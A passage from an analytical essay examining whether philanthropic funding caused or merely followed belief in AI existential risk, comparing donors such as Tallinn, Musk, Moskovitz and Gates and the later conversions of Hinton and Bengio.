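FLI has chosen to address the public directly, among other things. In 2025 it started a programme for people who make videos and other online content about AI safety. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month. Buterin's gift presumably pays for much of this. Other groups were doing similar work. The British nonprofit ControlAI's own videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026,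 but one video that it paid a popular channel to make drew 1.6 million. A fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced video makers for eight weeks on the condition that 60 percent of their output in that time was about AI's effects on society.

Unlike research grants, these programmes are meant to change beliefs. They weaken the charge that donors only court elites, but they fit the amplification claim very well. It is less certain that they work, because views show that the programmes reached an audience, not that they convinced it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships.

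Sponsorship doesn't seem to have persuaded Hank Green, either. His science channel made a sponsored episode with ControlAI that drew 1.8 million views. He told the Inquirer that he took the various opinions about AI seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe that AI would kill us.

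## What the cases show about cause and effect

The donors came to AI safety in such different ways that no single explanation fits them all. The table compares them on the five questions from the first section.

| Donor | What persuaded them | First gift to AI safety | Earlier interest in AI | Financial stake in AI | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Yudkowsky's essays, from about 2007 | $5,000 to SIAI, about 2009 | None known | DeepMind and Anthropic, after the belief | His email to Yudkowsky before the gift |
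| Elon Musk | Probably a talk with Hassabis in 2012 | $10 million to FLI, 2015 | Perhaps since college | DeepMind, soon after the talk | His public warnings in 2014 |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Karnofsky's advice; for Moskovitz, also later progress in AI | Part of FLI's grants, 2015 | Moskovitz invested in AI in 2012 | Vicarious before the first gift, Anthropic after | Karnofsky's writing from 2014 and 2016; Moskovitz's memories in 2025 |
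| Brian and Sabine Atkins | For Brian, probably debates on the Extropians' list | SIAI's founding, 2000 | Yes, at least Brian | None known | Brian's emails, some months after the founding |
| Peter Thiel | Unclear, perhaps Yudkowsky | Matching gifts to SIAI, 2005–06 | Unclear | DeepMind, after the first gift | No statement of fear from the time |
| James Martin | His own study of the century's dangers | Part of his 2005 gift to Oxford | No special interest known | None known | His book, a year after the gift |
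| Sam Bankman-Fried | Probably EA advisers | By 2022 | None known | Anthropic, order unclear | An interview in early 2022 |
| Anthropic's founders | Debates within the field, by 2013 for Amodei | Mostly pledged, not yet given | Yes | Anthropic, after the belief | The 2013 transcript |

Tallinn, Musk and Amodei left evidence of their concern from before they gave or pledged money. The evidence is weakest for the largest donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, who supply well over half of the field's outside funding. Neither is known to have called AI dangerous before their first grant. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Tallinn's fund gave about 6 percent of the outside money in 2025, so a defender who proves that Tallinn was persuaded before he gave has proved it for only a small part of the total.

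### An effect can also be a cause

The reply concludes that the money was an effect of the ideas and not a separate cause of the field's rise. Even if every donor believed before giving, only the first of these claims follows. If an article about house fires persuades someone to buy a smoke alarm, and the alarm later wakes her in time to escape, both the article and the alarm helped cause her escape. Similarly, an essay can persuade a donor to make a gift that pays somebody's salary for ten years. The gift is an intermediate cause, one that passes on the influence of an earlier cause.

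It is harder to say whether the gifts were also necessary for the field to grow. That depends on how much effect the ideas would have had without money. They had some, since Yudkowsky's worry grew from 2002 to 2005 while SIAI had hardly any money. But unpaid people rarely run conferences or spend years on research. And Karnofsky changed his mind partly because of a conference that Tallinn had helped to pay for, so an earlier gift helped cause his belief.

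Even a true conversion story can't show that donors chose AI safety because its arguments were the best they heard. A defender could make this more careful claim while accepting that the money mattered. On this view, donors heard many appeals, were persuaded by the best one, and gave money to act on that decision. The money was a cause, but the merit of the ideas explains where it went.

### Two worlds with the same stories

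In a hypothetical example, 50 causes each need a rich backer. Advocates for each cause make their case to ten rich people, who judge it independently, and persuading one of them is enough to fund the cause.

In world one, all 50 causes are equally good, and each of a cause's ten listeners has a 1 percent chance of being persuaded. The chance that at least one of the ten agrees is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. So about 5 of the 50 causes get money, by luck alone.

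In world two, 5 causes are strong and 45 are weak. A strong cause has a 40 percent chance of persuading each listener, and a weak one has a 0.1 percent chance. A strong cause then gets a donor 99.4 percent of the time, and a weak one about 1 percent of the time. Again about 5 causes get money, but nearly all of them are strong.

In both worlds, donors would truthfully tell a reporter much the same story. They had never thought about the subject, then read an essay or met a philosopher, became convinced, and gave. In world one, though, 45 equally good causes have no such story because nobody happened to say yes to them. A conversion story can explain why a donor supported a cause, but not why that cause was funded when others weren't.

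The worlds do differ in ways that an outsider could check, at least in principle:

| | World one | World two |
|---|---|---|
| Causes that find a donor, on average | 4.8 | 5.4, of which 5.0 are strong |
| Funded causes that persuaded at least two of their ten listeners | 4.5 percent | 88 percent |
| Chance that another listener would have given if one donor had never existed | 8.6 percent | 99 percent for a strong cause |

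The last row concerns whether a particular donor was necessary. In world two, a strong cause that loses its donor almost certainly has another, while in world one it probably gets no funding. So we can't work out how much Tallinn mattered without knowing how persuasive the case for AI safety was to people like him.

The middle row supports the reply, because AI safety has persuaded several rich people and a second convert is about 20 times as likely in world two as in world one. But that ratio holds only if the listeners judge for themselves. Suppose that in world one the first convert's money and reputation give each of the other nine a 30 percent chance of agreeing. The chance of a second convert is then 96 percent, and having two donors is no longer evidence of merit.

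The real donors fall somewhere between these extremes. Different people persuaded Tallinn and Musk, but the ideas may have had a common source, since *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that DeepMind's founders had a connection to Yudkowsky. A common source isn't a serious problem, because two people can hear the same argument and judge it separately. Karnofsky's judgment was less independent, because he relied so much on other people's reactions.

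"Strong" in this example also means only that a cause persuades people. An argument might appeal to rich programmers because it implies that software is the most important thing in the world. It would then persuade many of them whether or not it was true, and counting converts would not show why they were persuaded.

### Rich people who heard the case and did not fund it

To estimate how persuasive the arguments were, we need to know who heard them and said no. Mark Zuckerberg is the clearest example. On November 19, 2014, he had Musk to dinner at his Palo Alto home with two of Facebook's leading AI researchers and two other executives. The hosts tried to talk Musk out of his fears. According to Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, Musk told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Neither side gave way. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018)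 reports that in 2017 Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" and said he didn't understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

Zuckerberg is a useful comparison to Moskovitz because both fortunes came from Facebook, which they founded together. But Moskovitz had left the company and was taking advice on how to give his money away, while Zuckerberg employed AI researchers who thought the fear of AI was silly.

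Larry Page disagreed for a different reason. At Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015, he described a future in which people merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed until the best one won. When Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "speciesist", the insult Musk later cited in court. Metz and colleagues spoke to two guests, so this account doesn't depend on Musk alone. Page seems to have understood the argument. He apparently accepted that machines might surpass people but minded much less than Musk did, so evidence about AI's abilities probably wouldn't have changed his mind.

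Both men ran companies that were building AI, so they had a reason to dismiss the danger. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence against the arguments, just as agreement from someone who profits from agreeing would be weak evidence for them.

Bill Gates accepted much of the case and still gave little. In 2015 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, quotes Gates asking of people who said AI was not a problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's letter about extinction. Yet his best-known gift to AI safety is a recent grant from his foundation to LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started in 2025. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that LawZero did not disclose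 the amount, but its total funding had risen from $30 million to more than $35 million. The grant was probably a few million dollars at most, which is very little for one of the world's largest foundations.

Gates may have thought the danger was far off. In 2022 he told OpenAI's leaders that he doubted large language models could work and would stay sceptical until one passed an advanced biology test. That August they showed him GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 questions right. In his annual letter of January 2026 he named misuse by bad actors and job losses as the two biggest challenges of the next decade, according to eWeek's *Bill Gates*. By August 2026 he was warning that AI companies were "just full speed ahead". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that recent progress had far exceeded his expectations, and that the industry was ignoring milestones it had once said would call for more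 caution.

Gates's case is a problem for the reply's third premise, that belief in the danger caused the gift. He had the belief, at least in a mild form, and far more money than Tallinn. But his foundation was already committed to global health, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune had no fixed purpose. Whether persuaded people become major donors seems to depend a good deal on what their money was already meant for.

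We can't estimate from these three men how often the arguments for AI safety persuaded rich people, because nobody has counted how many seriously considered them. We know about these three because they are famous and argued in front of other people. A rich person who read two of Yudkowsky's essays in 2008 and got bored would have left no trace. If 20 rich people seriously considered the case and 6 gave, the arguments were very persuasive. If 1,000 considered it and 6 gave, they were much less so.

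### Foundations with other worries about AI

Other donors looked at AI and became concerned about different things. In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, listed the members' interests as the arts, labour, democracy, education and security. Its president, John Palfrey, told AP that the stakes were "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies".

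Humanity AI's first shared grants, in May 2026, totaled more than $18 million, including $10 million for an open call for proposals, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Several went to groups that work on immediate problems. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for training journalists to report on AI, helping colleges decide how to adopt it, and holding technology companies accountable for their effects on the economy.

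The people who run these foundations are presumably as sincere as Tallinn. They could also describe how they were persuaded, but that would not be evidence that their concerns deserve more money than extinction risk does. Nothing suggests that they studied the argument about extinction and rejected it. A foundation that has supported workers or artists for decades will naturally ask what AI means for them.

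The coalition's pledge averages $100 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient publicly gave to AI safety in 2025. If both sets of donors believe what they say, sincerity can't explain the difference. Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth explains part of it. If they had been persuaded instead that AI's main danger was to workers, the field that studies harm to workers might have been the larger one. This supports the amplification claim, because how far an argument spreads depends partly on the wealth of the donors who back it, which has nothing to do with the argument's quality.

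### Hinton and Bengio

Researchers who changed their minds without a donor's help would be better evidence that the ideas could spread on their own. The two most famous are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who, with LeCun, won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Both began warning about human extinction in 2023.

Hinton gave his reasons that May in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). A Google system called PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long used as a test of whether a program understood anything. Chatbots knew thousands of times more than any person with about a hundredth as many connections as a brain, which suggested that they had a better way of learning. Many copies of one model could also each learn from different data and share the results by copying their connection strengths. He estimated that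 they could exchange trillions of bits a second this way, while people exchange hundreds by talking. For about 50 years he had assumed that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain, and he suddenly thought it might already be better.

None of these reasons came from a grant. But Hinton had met the arguments long before. In 2015 a reporter from The New Yorker overheard him talking to Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". Asked whether people could control it, he said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. So he already accepted the most worrying part of the case, and by 2023 he had mainly changed his estimate of how soon the problem would arrive. Donors had paid for Bostrom's institute, so their money may have helped Hinton hear the arguments early. Hearing them doesn't seem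 to have influenced him much, since he went on building AI for years.

In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio says he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about losing control of AI, but it did not change his course, because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two it had impressed him. After GPT-4, he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make a powerful AI agent controllable.

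In *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, Bengio told the journalist Garrison Lovely that he had first come across the idea of AI risk about ten years earlier. He said that one of his students, David Krueger, was very concerned about it, but that he himself "didn't really pay too much attention". Russell's book persuaded him that the problem was hard, and the new systems persuaded him that it was near.

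But Bengio had received donors' money six years before he spoke out. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for AI safety research, including $1.6 million for him and his co-investigators. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) says that he had proposed several lines of research and that his views on safety overlapped significantly with the funder's. The $400,000 a year was the most he thought he could usefully spend on the subject. Open Philanthropy also hoped he would draw his students into the safety community, since many of the field's best young researchers passed through his laboratory.

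In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a 2017 LessWrong discussion, an anonymous commenter recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive" three years earlier and thought FLI's conference that year had changed his mind. Another commenter credited Krueger with the change. These are only impressions, but they were made at the time, and they suggest that Bengio was more interested in safety then than his later account implies.

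A critic can fairly object that donors had some influence on both men. FLI's conferences, Bostrom's institute and the grant to Montreal all helped to keep the arguments in front of people who built AI. But after years of this funding, Bengio was still "quite content" to go on as before, and ChatGPT changed that within months. Most likely, donors helped to make the argument familiar, and both men came to see it as urgent because of progress in AI.

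Donors who wanted to prevent a catastrophe also helped to create some of the evidence that later persuaded other people to worry. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came from OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found because he feared AI. Systems that could alarm Hinton and Bengio would very likely have appeared anyway, because by then Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with far more money than any donor had, and PaLM came from Google.

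After Bengio changed his mind, he started LawZero with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Google's former chief executive, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Persuasion came before money here, as the reply describes, although the gifts also made him more influential.

### Stories told years later

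Some of these accounts can be checked against older documents, and they often turn out to be too simple. For example, Musk testified that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk placed the conversation in 2015. But Musk's emails show that he had agreed to Altman's plan for a laboratory in June, and the party was in July. Unless Page had already used the word, which is possible because the two had been arguing for years, the insult came too late to explain the laboratory. It could still have hardened Musk's resolve. Axios calls this an "oft-told story", and repetition may have turned one cause among several into the only one. The claim that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity from Google also suited Musk's lawsuit.

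Hinton and Bengio had less to gain, but their accounts are still a little misleading. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton said he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat before". He may have ignored it in his work, but he already had a grim answer when a reporter asked about it in 2015. Bengio's essay doesn't mention the 2017 grant. The omission is innocent, since he was writing about his feelings and not his funding, but it would give the wrong impression to a reader who wants to know whether donors influenced him.

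None of these errors makes the belief insincere. People seem to remember fairly well that they changed their minds, but much less well when or why. They also tend to choose a cause that makes a good story, such as a quarrel beside a fire pit or a machine that understands a joke. The reply depends on the order of events and the reason for the change, which are the details people remember badly.

### What converted sceptics are evidence of

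The best defence of the reply is that several people who knew the arguments and had publicly or professionally resisted them were later persuaded. Karnofsky and Amodei had both criticised SIAI's ideas. Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers building the technology, and Bengio found it painful to think that his work might prove destructive. If donors had simply been buying agreement, they would have had little reason to start with people this hard to win over, two of whom didn't need the money.

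A sceptic's conversion is better evidence of persuasion than an enthusiast's because luck and taste explain it less easily. Tallinn quickly took to Yudkowsky's essays, whereas Karnofsky had a low opinion of SIAI but came to agree with it about the danger from AI.

The sceptics also moved for a reason that was already part of the dispute, much of which had always been about timing. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told the New Yorker in 2015 that many of the disagreements "come down to what time scale you are thinking about", and Karnofsky had said the same to Tallinn in 2011. AI then improved much faster than Hinton, Bengio, Gates and Moskovitz had expected, and all four became more worried. People who are following an argument react this way when one of its premises starts to look true, and donors could not have arranged that by paying for conferences.

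These conversions are not fully independent. Bengio drew on a talk by Hinton when he explained why digital minds might surpass ours, and both were reacting to the same few systems. LeCun, who shared their prize, heard the same arguments at Zuckerberg's table and at FLI's 2017 conference, saw the same progress, and remained unconvinced. Still, the three are a fairer sample than the donors, because the prize committee chose them for other reasons before two of them changed their minds, whereas the donors came to our attention because they agreed to give.

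A better test would use a longer list drawn up in the same way, such as everyone who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010 or led a large AI laboratory in 2015. One could then count how many had encountered the arguments, how many had come to accept them, and how many had later stopped accepting them. If the arguments had no force, people who studied them further should have stopped accepting them about as often as they started. Most of the people described here who changed their minds became more worried, with Thiel perhaps the main exception. But they are a small group, and most of them are well known partly because they became worried.
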